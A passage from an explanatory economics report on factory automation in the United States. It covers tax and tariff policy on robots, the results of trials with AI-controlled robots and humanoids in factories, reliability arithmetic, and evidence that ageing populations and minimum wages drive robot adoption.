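A corporation that pays the 21% federal tax rate and buys the $250,000 robot can therefore cut its first-year tax bill by $52,500, if it has enough taxable profit. It would eventually have received the same deductions under the old law, so it gains only from getting them sooner.

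That gain is small. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that the law reduced the effective tax rate on corporations' equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, but its user cost by only 2.5%. Taxes are a small part of the cost of a machine that wears out quickly. For firms that don't pay corporate tax, such as partnerships, user cost fell by 3.6%.

If the same percentage applies to the $37,300 yearly cost of buying the robot, a corporation saves about $930 a year, but the one-shift robot still loses roughly $7,600. A firm short of cash may value the early deduction more than this suggests, because the money arrives just after it pays for the machine.

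The Congressional Research Service expects the law's faster deductions to increase business investment by only 0.7 to 2.0%. Some recent research found much stronger responses to tax cuts, though the Service thinks those estimates may reflect errors in measuring user cost. The law gave a much larger benefit to factory buildings, which firms can now also deduct in the first year. It reduced corporations' user cost for these buildings by 15.5%, so it encourages building new plants more than adding robots to old ones.

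ITIF's proposed 25% tax credit would have a larger effect. If it covered the whole installation, it would save the firm $62,500 and reduce the robot's user cost to about $48,000. The one-shift robot would then be barely worth buying, but taxpayers would have spent $62,500 to get the firm to buy a machine that costs more than the labour it saves. This could be worthwhile only if other firms learned from the installation, as Atkinson expects.

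### The investigation into imported robots

While Congress was making machines cheaper, the Trump administration was considering a tax on imported ones. On 2 September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Comments Sought in US Section 232 Investigation of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2025), the department didn't announce the investigation until 26 September and gave the public three weeks to comment.

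Besides robots, the investigation covered products including computer-controlled machine tools, presses, industrial furnaces, laser cutters, and equipment for welding and handling parts, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. A tariff on all of these would affect most of the hardware in a robot installation, as well as many factories that have no robots.

In its comment to the department, the think tank FDD (2025) said the United States depended on imported robots mainly because close allies, especially Japan, Germany and South Korea, had specialised in making them for decades. The United States had introduced the first industrial robot in car making but then invested too little to keep its lead.

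In a proclamation announced on 28 October 2026, President Trump found that imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security, but he set no tariffs (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). He told Lutnick and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, to negotiate with trading partners and update him within 180 days, by late April 2027. If the talks fail, he may impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production.

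The proclamation argues that the country needs these machines to make aircraft, ships, tanks and munitions, and that American firms don't produce enough of them. It also warns of cybersecurity weaknesses in components from "certain foreign entities", which it doesn't name.

Trump had also recently chosen talks over tariffs for wind turbines and commercial aircraft, according to Yam News, a Taiwanese site. Robot buyers don't face a new tariff for now, but they don't know what a machine ordered for 2027 or 2028 will cost. The threat of a tariff gives them a reason to order early, which might explain part of the jump in American robot orders in the third quarter of 2026.

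Some related equipment already costs more. In April 2026 Trump set a temporary 15% duty on fixed industrial machinery as part of his tariffs on products made with steel, aluminium and copper, according to the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*.

### A ban on new foreign mobile robots

In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most devices that use radio, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots. The law firm Sidley's guide to the decision, *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), explains that companies can't import or sell these models without special approval from the Department of War. They must apply by 1 January 2028 and describe their plans to hire, invest and expand factories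 in the United States.

The ban covers new models of the vehicles that carry parts between machines, and it applies equally to Japanese, German and Chinese robots. It doesn't cover fixed industrial robots, as the IFR confirms, and companies can still sell models that the FCC has already authorised.

To count as American, a robot must be made in the United States, and domestic parts must account for more than 65% of the cost of its parts, rising to 75% in 2029. If the parts in a humanoid cost $40,000, its maker must spend less than $14,000 on foreign ones now and less than $10,000 from 2029. This will be hard. Bob Little, a former head of robot strategy at the components maker Novanta, worries most about the shortage of American suppliers of sensors, actuators (the motors and mechanisms that move a robot's joints) and precision gears, according to Yam News.

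### Taxing the machines a country wants

A tariff on imported robots would work against the government's aim of rebuilding manufacturing. Critics of the Section 232 investigation warned that it would raise equipment costs for American factories, according to ifeng. The increase depends on what the tariff covers. A 25% tariff on the arm alone, at a border value of $20,000, would add $5,000 to the price of the example installation and about $750 to its yearly user cost, cancelling most of the benefit of the 2025 tax law.

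If the tariff also covered the gripper, sensors, safety equipment and conveyors, and all of them were imported, it could add as much as $28,000 in total, or about $4,200 a year. That is about four and a half times what the firm gains from the tax law. The two-shift robot would still pay for itself, in 3.6 years instead of 3.2, but plants with smaller savings would drop their plans.

The industries that depend on these machines produce far more than the industry that makes them. *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proclamation cites $7.1 trillion of manufactured goods shipped in 2024 and about $86 billion of equipment produced. A tariff might help the equipment makers, but it would raise costs for the much larger group of manufacturers that buy from them. It could even hurt American robot makers if it applied to the gears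 and sensors they import.

Supporters of a tariff can argue that American robot makers will never reach a competitive scale while buyers can choose cheaper imports, and that a few years of higher prices would be worth it. Some foreign companies are already expanding in the United States. Yam News mentions investments announced by the Japanese robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, and by Teradyne Robotics, an American company whose cobots come from Denmark. The government could also pay firms to build robots in the United States, which would increase domestic supply without raising robot prices for factories, though taxpayers would pay for it.

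Relying on foreign robots also carries a different security risk from relying on foreign oil or ammunition. If imports stopped, the robots already in American factories would keep working until they needed parts that nobody in the country made. Stockpiling spare parts could reduce this risk fairly cheaply. But a country that suddenly needed to build many new weapons factories would need either its own robot industry or allies who could still deliver robots.

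## What can AI-controlled robots do in a factory?

The robot in the cost example does three-quarters of a worker's job. In many factory jobs an ordinary industrial robot could do far less, because it can't handle parts that move, bend or differ slightly from one another. AI has begun to remove this limit. By late 2026 AI-controlled robots could do a few narrow factory tasks about as fast as people, but most humanoids in factories were still being tested.

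### Why ordinary robots need everything in its place

An engineer usually programs a robot arm by recording a series of positions, along with actions such as closing the gripper. The arm then repeats them with little feedback from its surroundings, as Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*.

Robots that repeat fixed movements work well on car bodies because clamps hold each piece of sheet metal in almost exactly the same place, so the robot can repeat the same welds hundreds of times a day. They also work well for painting car bodies and stacking identical boxes. But if a part is 5 mm out of place, the robot welds or grips 5 mm off target. Feeders and fixtures can hold most rigid parts in position, though each usually suits only one product, and no fixture can make a loose cable take the same shape every time. People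 therefore still do much of the wiring, packing and final assembly, even in plants with hundreds of robots.

### What AI adds

The simplest addition to a robot is a camera with software that finds a part and its orientation. The robot's ordinary program then adjusts the arm's path to match. This lets the arm take parts out of a jumbled bin or weld a seam that isn't quite straight. Similar software can spot a crack or a bad weld. Kim and colleagues use a camera on the arm to guide it towards an electric motor. Software estimates how far the gripper is from its target position, moves the arm, and repeats this until the gripper is in place.

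Developers also train control programs in simulation, where a virtual robot can attempt a movement millions of times without breaking anything. They vary the friction, weights and lighting so that the program still works when the real factory differs from the virtual one. This has worked well for walking but less well for handling cloth and cables, which are hard to simulate accurately, so developers also need recordings of real robots.

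Those recordings are slow to collect. A training centre in Cixi, China, has 40 robots practising tasks from nine local industries and expects to provide more than 90 hours of useful training a day, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). At 90 hours a day, it would take about three years to match the 100,000 hours of real robot movements used to train Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a model cited in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026).

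### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. A factory can use one to teach a robot a new task by example instead of programming every position. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Siemens tried this with a model called π0.5 at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two robot arms had to take a clear plastic bag, containing a manual and a cable, from a pile and fit it into a box beside the product, low enough for the box to close.

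The system works in five steps:

1. A camera on each arm and another fixed to the workstation take pictures. The model receives these with an instruction such as "put the bag in the box".
2. A vision-language model, which its developers have already trained on huge numbers of images and texts, converts this input into numbers that represent the objects in the scene and the task.
3. A second network, the action head, turns these numbers into a short sequence of arm and gripper positions. Models in the π0 family do this by flow matching, as *HarnessPAI* (2026) explains. The network starts with random movements and adjusts them in stages until they resemble what a human operator would have done.
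4. The arms expect 500 commands a second, so software fills in the points between these positions, and the motors move the joints.
5. While the arms carry out one sequence, the computer works out the next from new pictures.

π0.5 came with general skills from its maker, the American company Physical Intelligence, but Siemens had to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the new task. Operators steered the arms using the motion tracking of a virtual-reality headset, while a computer recorded the pictures and movements. Fine-tuning then adjusted the numbers inside the model to bring its movements closer to the operators'.

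After practising in a laboratory, the team recorded 2,535 examples in the factory, about ten hours in all. The first 693 were easy, with few bags, all within the gripper's reach. The team then added 199 in which the arms first had to reposition a bag, 1,401 with crowded and jumbled piles, and 242 that showed how to recover from mistakes such as picking up two bags at once.

In the final tests, the arms had a minute for each bag in a pile of 30, and Zhu and colleagues write that the success rates "did not meet expectations". Their breakdown of errors suggests about 13 failures in each of the two most realistic trials, a success rate of around 57%. In 65% of the failures, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. The cameras often had a poor view. The model also had no memory of what it had just done, which made repetitive movements hard to learn. The team therefore gave up on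 having it shake the bag to settle the contents, as a person would.

### Humanoids in car plants

In 2025 Figure 02, a humanoid robot made by the Californian company Figure AI, positioned sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW Group (2026) says the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months. It worked ten-hour shifts and moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, according to Bridge Classic Cars' *BMW Group to Use Humanoid Robots in German Production*.

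The robot loaded three parts per car and averaged one part every 50 seconds, including any time it spent waiting for the line. It ran for the equivalent of 125 full shifts over ten months, a period with about 215 weekdays. The totals don't show how often a person had to step in. Ordinary robots can also load sheet metal if the parts arrive in fixed positions, so the pilot is better evidence of endurance than of new abilities.

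Its successor, Figure 03, takes parts out of containers, where they may have shifted in transit, and puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. A vision-language-action model called Helix 02 controls its hands, arms and feet together, so it can reach for a part while stepping sideways. The robot runs for four to five hours on a charge, so two have to take turns to cover a full shift. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* describes this as a test, and BMW has given no target for how many robots it will use.

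In Leipzig, BMW Group is testing AEON, a humanoid on wheels, to assemble batteries and make components. Hyundai and Tesla also have humanoids in their plants. But Loupia (2026), in *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles*, reports that several economists and robotics researchers doubt the efficiency gains that the makers promise. People were still faster than the robots in August 2026, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

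### Chinese trials and Chinese orders

The results from China are more impressive, though most come from companies that sell the robots. Xinhua reports that a robot called the G2 cut screw threads into holes in aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, a job that had taken a worker about 18. This compares the robot's best time with the worker's usual one, and the part is rigid, which suits machines.

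At an electronics plant, a G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds. This is a good result, but it doesn't rule out occasional failures, since a robot that failed once in 760 attempts on average would still have about a 5% chance of such a run. *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł* (Wojciechowska, 2026) describes a longer test, a six-day live broadcast of G2 robots in a working factory, in which the success rate was close to 100%.

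Clothing is harder for robots to make because cloth slips and stretches. Aitu, a company in Zhejiang province, is testing robots in several garment factories, where they separate pieces of fabric and lay them in sewing machines. Aitu says they succeed 97% of the time with one product and one type of fabric. But in June 2026 its chief executive said they were 20 to 30% as efficient as a person, according to the Chinese news outlet 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026). At a trade fair, one robot took ten seconds just to bring a piece of cloth to the table.

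Aitu expects its robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. A robot running around the clock at a quarter of human speed would do three-quarters of the work of one person on a single shift, so it would have to be very cheap.

Announced orders, plans and production capacity are far larger than these trials, but they don't show how many robots are at work. Jack Technology, a sewing-machine maker, has agreed an order for 2,000 humanoids, and the carmaker BYD planned to put more than 20,000 of its own in its factories during 2026. The Chinese government wants to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of the year. In the United States, Figure AI can build 12,000 robots a year and hopes to reach 100,000 within four years.

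Reporting by 潮新闻 suggests that humanoid robots lagged behind the plans for them. Humanoids that had been training at a Zeekr car factory had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. When the outlet's reporter asked several manufacturers to show their humanoids at work, all of them declined, most often because the robots were in the laboratory.

### AI-guided arms on a Korean production line

Some of the clearest evidence that AI can take over a difficult factory job comes from two robot arms that Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, installed on an electric motor production line in Pohang. Their task was to pick up a motor, push three flexible cables into holes with only 0.3 to 0.6 mm to spare, and solder them. Machines already did most of the other work on the line, but skilled workers had always done this step by hand.

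Kim and colleagues, who all work for Neuromeka, used AI only where parts varied. Ordinary programs handled the rest, including the order of the steps. The team needed less than 20 minutes of recorded examples for each task, compared with ten hours at Siemens.

The robot arms produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, and 322 of the 324 cable operations succeeded. A motor took 159 seconds on average, compared with 141 for an experienced worker. Because the arms had no safety fence, they slowed down or stopped whenever someone came close. Even with these delays, they made about 20.9 motors an hour, nearly matching the 21.3 or so that a worker would make with the usual ten-minute break each hour.

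A worker still had to bring parts and take away finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes. Previously, one operator ran a dipping machine, soldered the cables and tested the motors, which took about 319 seconds per motor. Dipping and testing take only 156 seconds of that. If the operator can do both while the arms solder, the same person could produce a motor about every 172 seconds, or about 85% more motors per hour. This is an upper limit, since it leaves no time for clearing faults.

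Neuromeka's test lasted less than one shift, so it can't show how the arms would perform after months of wear. But it took place on a live production line, with routine quality checks and a direct comparison with workers, and few of the humanoid trials had all three.

### Why 99% can be too low

Most products go through many steps, so even a low failure rate at each step adds up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that 20 steps all succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and nearly one product in five would need someone to fix it.

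| Success per step | All of 20 steps succeed | All of 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 22% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

Suppose a production line with 20 steps is meant to make one product a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift. That requires 9,600 operations. If each operation is 99% reliable, about 96 will fail, or one every five minutes. If each failure stops the line for three minutes, the plant needs almost 13 hours to make those 480 products. At 99.99% reliability, the line stops about once per shift.

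Small differences in reliability close to 100% therefore matter a great deal. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, argue that a 50-station line needs almost constant human attention at 99% reliability, but that people could supervise it remotely at 99.99%. All three have ties to a robotics company, and their claim about remote supervision is a prediction. But the arithmetic shows that a manufacturer needs a more precise figure than "close to 100%" to work out how many people it can do without.

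In this calculation, every failure is final, but a robot that notices its mistakes can do better. If it detects nine out of ten failures and its second attempt works 99% of the time, the success rate rises from 99% to about 99.9% per step, and from 82% to 98% for 20 steps. Neuromeka's arms use a force sensor to detect when a cable gets stuck, then pull it back a few millimetres and try again. Both of their failures happened because the software wrongly registered a cable as fully inserted, so the arm moved on.

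### Cloth, cables, screws and faults

Robots can now insert cables and handle cloth, but only under narrow conditions. Neuromeka's robot arms work with one motor design, and a person first puts the cables in a holder. Aitu's robots load sewing machines but can't yet guide the cloth through them, and a robot trained on one fabric may struggle with another. Fang and colleagues roughly estimate that robots can handle about 95% of electronics assembly tasks with rigid parts, but only 30 to 50% of those that involve flexible cables, very tight connectors or force-sensitive insertion.

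Humanoid robots still have difficulty with screws. Tan Dapeng, an engineer at Zhejiang University of Technology, told 潮新闻 that a robot has to line up the threads, and that an experienced mechanic will adjust the angle by hand if a nut is slightly out of shape. Special-purpose machines have driven standard screws for decades, so a factory that makes large batches may not need a humanoid to do it, though a plant that makes many different products might.

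Recovering from faults may be the most valuable skill, and it is awkward to train. The Siemens operators deliberately steered the arms into mistakes and recorded how to correct them, but these may not have been the mistakes the model would make by itself. Zhu and colleagues recommend letting the model run until it fails and then handing control to a person. Neuromeka used a similar method and needed only five extra examples for the cables and 14 for soldering.

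Another approach is to add software around the model without changing it. The system in *HarnessPAI* uses separate programs to locate the target, work out the geometry and check whether each action succeeded. Neuromeka similarly combines AI with ordinary programming.

### AI without robots

Many factories use AI to monitor products and machines without moving anything. At Spartanburg, BMW's AIQX system uses cameras and sensors to check how cars look and sound, and alerts workers on the line through their smart devices. Other software predicts when a machine will break down. For example, a change in a motor's vibration may mean that a bearing is wearing out, and technicians can then replace it during a planned stop. Experienced workers can often hear such problems, and software may preserve some of that skill when they retire.

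*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 US plants and found that only 22.8% used any AI in 2021. The survey counted AI in scheduling, quality control, maintenance, logistics and sales forecasting, as well as in robots. Managers most often named cost as the obstacle to adoption, followed by the lack of a suitable use. Adoption is probably much higher now, because the figures predate the recent robot models and the spread of chatbots.

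### Why productivity fell first

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that productivity fell at first in factories that adopted AI, and that early adopters later grew faster. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

Researchers scored each plant in the 2021 survey on how much AI it used, then compared plants of similar size, industry, equipment and management. A plant whose score was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between plants) was 1.33% less productive. If the plant with the lower score made $100 million of goods, the one with the higher score would make about $98.7 million from the same labour, equipment and other inputs.

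Such a comparison can mislead if well-run plants are more likely to adopt AI. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared plants whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers didn't. The second group used more AI. If expertise affects productivity only through AI use, the difference in productivity between the two groups is due to AI. By this method, the same increase in AI use cut productivity by about 44%.

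That figure applies to plants that adopted AI only because they happened to have the expertise, about 3% of the sample. Many of them had not digitised much of their work, so they may have been poorly prepared. An earlier version of the study put the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, so the estimate changes with how the researchers calculate it. The estimate would be too large if managers who said they didn't lack expertise were overconfident and ran worse plants. But among small workshops and single-plant firms, where that answer didn't predict AI use, it didn't predict productivity either, which counts against this explanation.

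A third method compared firms with their own earlier performance, using data on about 55,000 manufacturers from 2012 and 2017. The loss was about 2%. All three methods point to an initial fall. For a typical plant, the estimates of 1 to 2% are more believable than 44%.

In the survey, plants that adopted AI also built up more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff, which suggests that they were reorganising production and helps explain the fall. Between 2017 and 2021, early users of AI had stronger growth in jobs, sales and output per worker than other manufacturers. Greater use of AI was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over those four years, while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5%. These results cover only firms that survived until 2021, so they leave out any that the initial losses put out of business. The researchers also couldn't tell how long the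 average plant took to recover.

Plants at least 25 years old had the largest losses. Many of them dropped useful practices after adopting AI, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this accounts for about half of the older plants' loss. If Atkinson is right that American firms are mostly adding machines to old plants while China equips new ones, American manufacturers may lose more at first than Chinese ones.

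## Does scarce labour make firms automate?

Vance and Pritchett both assume that firms buy more machines when workers are scarce. Evidence from ageing countries and American minimum wages mostly supports this assumption, but scarce labour explains only part of the difference in robot use between countries and little of China's recent surge.

The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of labour and machines was "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that uses less of whatever has become more expensive. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, quotes this passage and sets out when the claim holds.

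### American machines in the 1850s

In 1962 the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that scarce labour helped explain why American industry mechanised so quickly in the 19th century. Land was plentiful, so people could earn a good living by farming, and American factories had to pay more than British ones to attract workers. British engineers who toured the United States in the 1850s were impressed by its machinery. One of them, the toolmaker Joseph Whitworth, attributed the use of machines to the scarcity and high cost of labour.

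Other economists found a problem with this explanation. Peter Temin pointed out in 1966 that interest rates were also higher in the United States, which made machines expensive to finance. Alexander Field later argued that American factories had much less capital per worker than British ones.

James and Skinner (1984), in *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox*, concluded that each side was right about different industries. The engineers had mostly admired a few skilled trades, such as making guns, clocks, furniture and farm tools, which produced only 7% of US manufacturing output in 1849. Workers in these trades earned $329 a year, compared with $237 in other factories, and machines let employers save on this expensive labour by using more of America's cheap raw materials. In the rest of manufacturing, according to James and Skinner's model, American factories used less capital per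 worker than British ones. Scarce labour therefore led to more machinery only where the savings were large enough to cover the high cost of borrowing.

Britain's wars with Napoleon provide a better test, because they took more than a tenth of the country's men out of the workforce. Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2022), in *Fighting for Growth*, found that areas with heavy recruitment adopted more labour-saving machines. But machines might have put men out of work and driven them to enlist, so the researchers also looked at recruitment that occurred because warships could easily reach the coast. It too led to more labour-saving machines, but not to more use of other new technology. Good access to the sea may also have helped trade, but that should have encouraged other technology too.

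Voth and colleagues also found that scarce labour and abundant mechanical skills reinforced each other. This is a bad sign for American factories today, which find maintenance technicians especially hard to hire.

### When scarcity discourages new technology

Scarce labour can also slow the adoption of technology. Acemoglu shows that scarcity encourages firms to develop and adopt technologies that reduce the marginal product of labour (the extra output from employing one more worker) and discourages technologies that increase it.

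Suppose better hand tools cost a plant $30,000 a year and raise each worker's annual output by $500. The tools are worth buying if the plant has 80 workers, because they bring in $40,000, but not if it can find only 50, because they then bring in $25,000. A machine that packs boxes by itself, by contrast, is worth most when packers are hard to find, because an extra packer adds little once the plant has the machine.

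A labour shortage could therefore lead a firm to buy robots and put off buying better tools for its workers. Acemoglu notes that most standard models of economic growth assume that technology makes workers more valuable and so predict that labour scarcity slows progress. Vance's claim that cheap labour inhibits innovation can hold for machines that replace workers but not for technology in general. The "pro-worker" tools that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson favour may be less profitable to develop if fewer people are available to use them.

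Scarce labour can also lead firms to buy machines without making the country more productive. The machines that Habakkuk described were worth buying in the United States because labour was expensive there. If they would have raised Britain's output by more than they cost, competitive British firms would have bought them too.

Acemoglu finds that labour scarcity can bring technological progress under some conditions, for example if firms learn from one another's technology for free. Even then, total output may fall, because better technology may not make up for the missing workers. Atkinson also assumes that firms learn from one another for free when he argues for subsidies.

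### When a firm automates a task

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, treat factory production as a collection of tasks, some of which a machine could do. Let W be the hourly wage, A the amount a worker produces in an hour relative to a machine, and P the hourly cost of the machine. The firm automates the task if:

W ÷ A > P

If a worker earns $30 an hour and produces 1.25 times as much as the machine, the effective cost of labour is $24. If the machine costs $26, the firm keeps the worker. A 15% wage rise increases the effective cost of labour to $27.60, and the firm then switches to the machine. Its proportional saving is:

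[1 ÷ (1 − z)] × [1 − (AP ÷ W)^(1 − z)]

Here z measures how easily the firm can replace one task with another. If z is 0, the firm needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and the saving is $1.60 ÷ $27.60, or 5.8%. If z is 0.5, the saving rises to 5.9% because the firm can do a little more of the task that has become cheaper and less of the others.

| Wage rise | Effective cost of labour | Cost of machine | Saving from automating (z = 0.5) |
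|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24.00 | $26.00 | None |
| 5% | $25.20 | $26.00 | None |
| 15% | $27.60 | $26.00 | 5.9% |
| 30% | $31.20 | $26.00 | 17.4% |

A wage rise of less than about 8% doesn't lead the firm to automate this task. But workers' advantage over machines varies from task to task, so a general rise in wages will usually make a few more tasks worth automating. Higher wages can't lead a firm to automate a task that machines can't do, though they increase the reward for inventing a machine that can.

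In their model, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people up to 55 do the manual production work, while older people do support work such as clerical and sales jobs. As the population ages and there are fewer people under 56 for each older person, production workers become scarcer and their wages rise. The assumption is a simplification, but in US data the share of workers in blue-collar jobs does fall sharply from about age 50 or 55.

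### Ageing and robots in 60 countries

To test the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the growth in robot numbers across 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the number of people aged 56 and over for every 100 people aged 21 to 55. They looked ahead to 2025 because a firm that bought a robot in 2013 would have been thinking about the workers available over the following 12 years or so.

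The average number of robots per thousand industrial workers rose from 0.6 to 3.5. It rose from 0.9 to 5.1 in the faster-ageing half of the countries and from 0.4 to 1.9 in the other half. Differences in ageing account for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries.

This pattern could arise even if ageing had no effect on automation. Immigrants are often young, so a country whose factories were doing well might attract more of them and age more slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which did not depend on robot purchases in the 1990s. With this method, they estimated that a 10-point rise in the ageing measure led to about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, with a wide margin of error of roughly 0.7 to 2.6 robots.

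Several further tests support the result. Ageing between 1950 and 1990 doesn't predict robot adoption after 1993, as it might if ageing countries had a lasting tendency to use more machines. When the years are split into two periods, countries tended to add more robots in the period when they aged faster. Robot adoption also responded most to ageing in industries that employ few older workers. For the same 10-point rise, factories making chemicals, plastics and medicines installed 0.25 more robots per thousand workers each year, while textile factories installed 0.05 more.

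The size of the effect is less certain. A summary of an earlier version of the study, NBER's *Automation Can Be a Response to an Aging Workforce* (2018), gave 0.9 robots instead of 1.6. It also attributed 25% of the difference in robot use between Germany and the United States to ageing. The published version puts the share at about 50%, or 80% if countries with more manufacturing get more weight.

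The main comparison excludes Japan, the best-known example of an ageing country with many robots, because the IFR changed what it counted as a robot there.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also found no link between population change and robot adoption once they took the age mix into account. On this evidence, a country could lose workers of all ages at the same rate and have no special reason to automate. Its factories would have fewer workers but also fewer customers at home.

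### Ageing in American towns and cities

Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar pattern across 722 local labour markets in the United States. They had no local robot counts, so they looked at whether each area had any systems integrators, which tend to set up near their customers. A 10-point rise in the ageing measure between 1990 and 2015 made an area 6.45 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with an average of 20% across all areas.

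This estimate also relies on past birth rates. A direct comparison of areas, with the same adjustments for industry and other differences, gives only about 1.5 points. Direct comparisons may understate the effect, since growing industrial areas attract young workers as well as integrators. But the gap between the two figures makes the American result less secure than the international one. An integrator's presence is also a weak indicator of how many robots local factories use.

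Wages provide some evidence that scarcity explains the link. In areas that were ageing faster, manufacturing workers' pay rose relative to other workers' pay, and the effect was stronger for blue-collar workers.

### Inventions, productivity and the labour share

Ageing countries also develop more automation technology relative to other inventions. Acemoglu and Restrepo examined US patents granted to inventors and companies from 69 countries. A 20-point rise in the ageing measure, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, increased robot-related patents by 24% relative to all patents. Patents for computers, nanotechnology and medicines showed no similar increase.

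The study measures robot patents relative to other patents, so it shows that ageing changes what people invent, as Hicks expected, but not whether they invent more in total. Vance's claim that cheap labour holds back innovation needs evidence that they do.

The new machines then spread to countries with different needs, which Pritchett complains about. In 2017 Germany and Japan made more than 80% of the robots installed worldwide.

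In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation that a country adopts because of its own ageing never pushes wages below their starting level, but machines developed elsewhere can. Acemoglu suggests this may help explain why workers have fared better in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States (Dizikes, 2021, *Companies' adoption of robots is partly due to shortages in middle-aged labor*).

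The researchers had productivity data on 24 countries from 1995 to 2007, but couldn't tell whether ageing raised or lowered output per worker overall. Their best estimate was a fall of 1.9% for a 10-point rise in the ageing measure, with a margin of error several times larger. Ageing can reduce output by leaving fewer people in their most productive years, and automation can offset this.

The difference between industries was clearer. In ageing countries, output per worker grew faster in industries where robots could do many of the tasks than in industries where they could do few. For a 10-point rise, the gap was 10 to 16%, depending on the method. An ageing country might therefore keep up its production of cars and electronics while falling behind in work that is hard to automate.

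The labour share, the part of income from production that goes to workers, fell by about 3 percentage points more for each 10-point rise in ageing. It fell most in four groups of industries that the Boston Consulting Group had identified as best suited to robots, including cars and electronics. A second measure of how easily robots could do an industry's work gave a similar but less clear result.

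### Minimum wages and robots

A minimum wage can change much faster than a population ages. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, studied American manufacturers from 1992 to 2021 and found that a 10% rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. This means about 108 firms adopted robots for every 100 that would otherwise have done so.

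The data cover about 240,000 single-site firms (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*). The researchers used customs records to identify when a firm began importing robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland. This method misses firms that bought robots from an American distributor or integrator, as many small manufacturers probably do.

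States that raise their minimum wage may differ from other states in many ways. The researchers therefore compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which have similar local economies but different minimum wages. The estimate was 8.4%, almost the same as in their broader comparison. However, a higher minimum wage might drive some labour-intensive firms to close or move across the border. Robot adoption would then look higher among the firms that stayed, even if none of them had changed its plans.

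Studies in other countries have found broadly similar results. In China, a 10% rise in the minimum wage made firms more likely to adopt robots between 2008 and 2012. After Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, plants with many workers doing simple, routine manual tasks were the most likely to respond by adopting robots. In Turkey, a 33.5% rise in the minimum wage in 2016 led medium-sized and large firms to import more robots but had no clear effect across all firms. This may be because small firms often can't use a robot enough to recover its cost.

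A higher minimum wage makes labour more expensive without making it scarcer. In a competitive labour market, firms respond by employing fewer people, and Acemoglu shows that this usually affects technology in the same way as a labour shortage.

The effect can differ if an employer has power over wages. The plant in the earlier example left 20 jobs empty because each extra worker would have cost it $47 an hour and brought in only $42. A machine that did the same job for $40 would have been worth buying. If a minimum wage forces the plant to pay everyone $27, an extra worker costs only that $27. This is less than the machine costs, so the plant hires people instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results suggest this isn't the usual outcome.

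An 8% increase is also small compared with what Atkinson wants. Most factory workers earn more than the minimum wage, so a 10% rise in everyone's pay might have a much larger effect. But even if the effect were three times as large, and the number of robots rose in line with the number of firms adopting them, American installations would increase only from 38,500 a year to about 48,000, too few to double the number of robots in use within eight years.

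Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't measure what happened to jobs. One of them, Robert Seamans, says in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the findings do not imply minimum wages are "inherently harmful", and recommends retraining affected workers.

### Cars, exports and cheap loans

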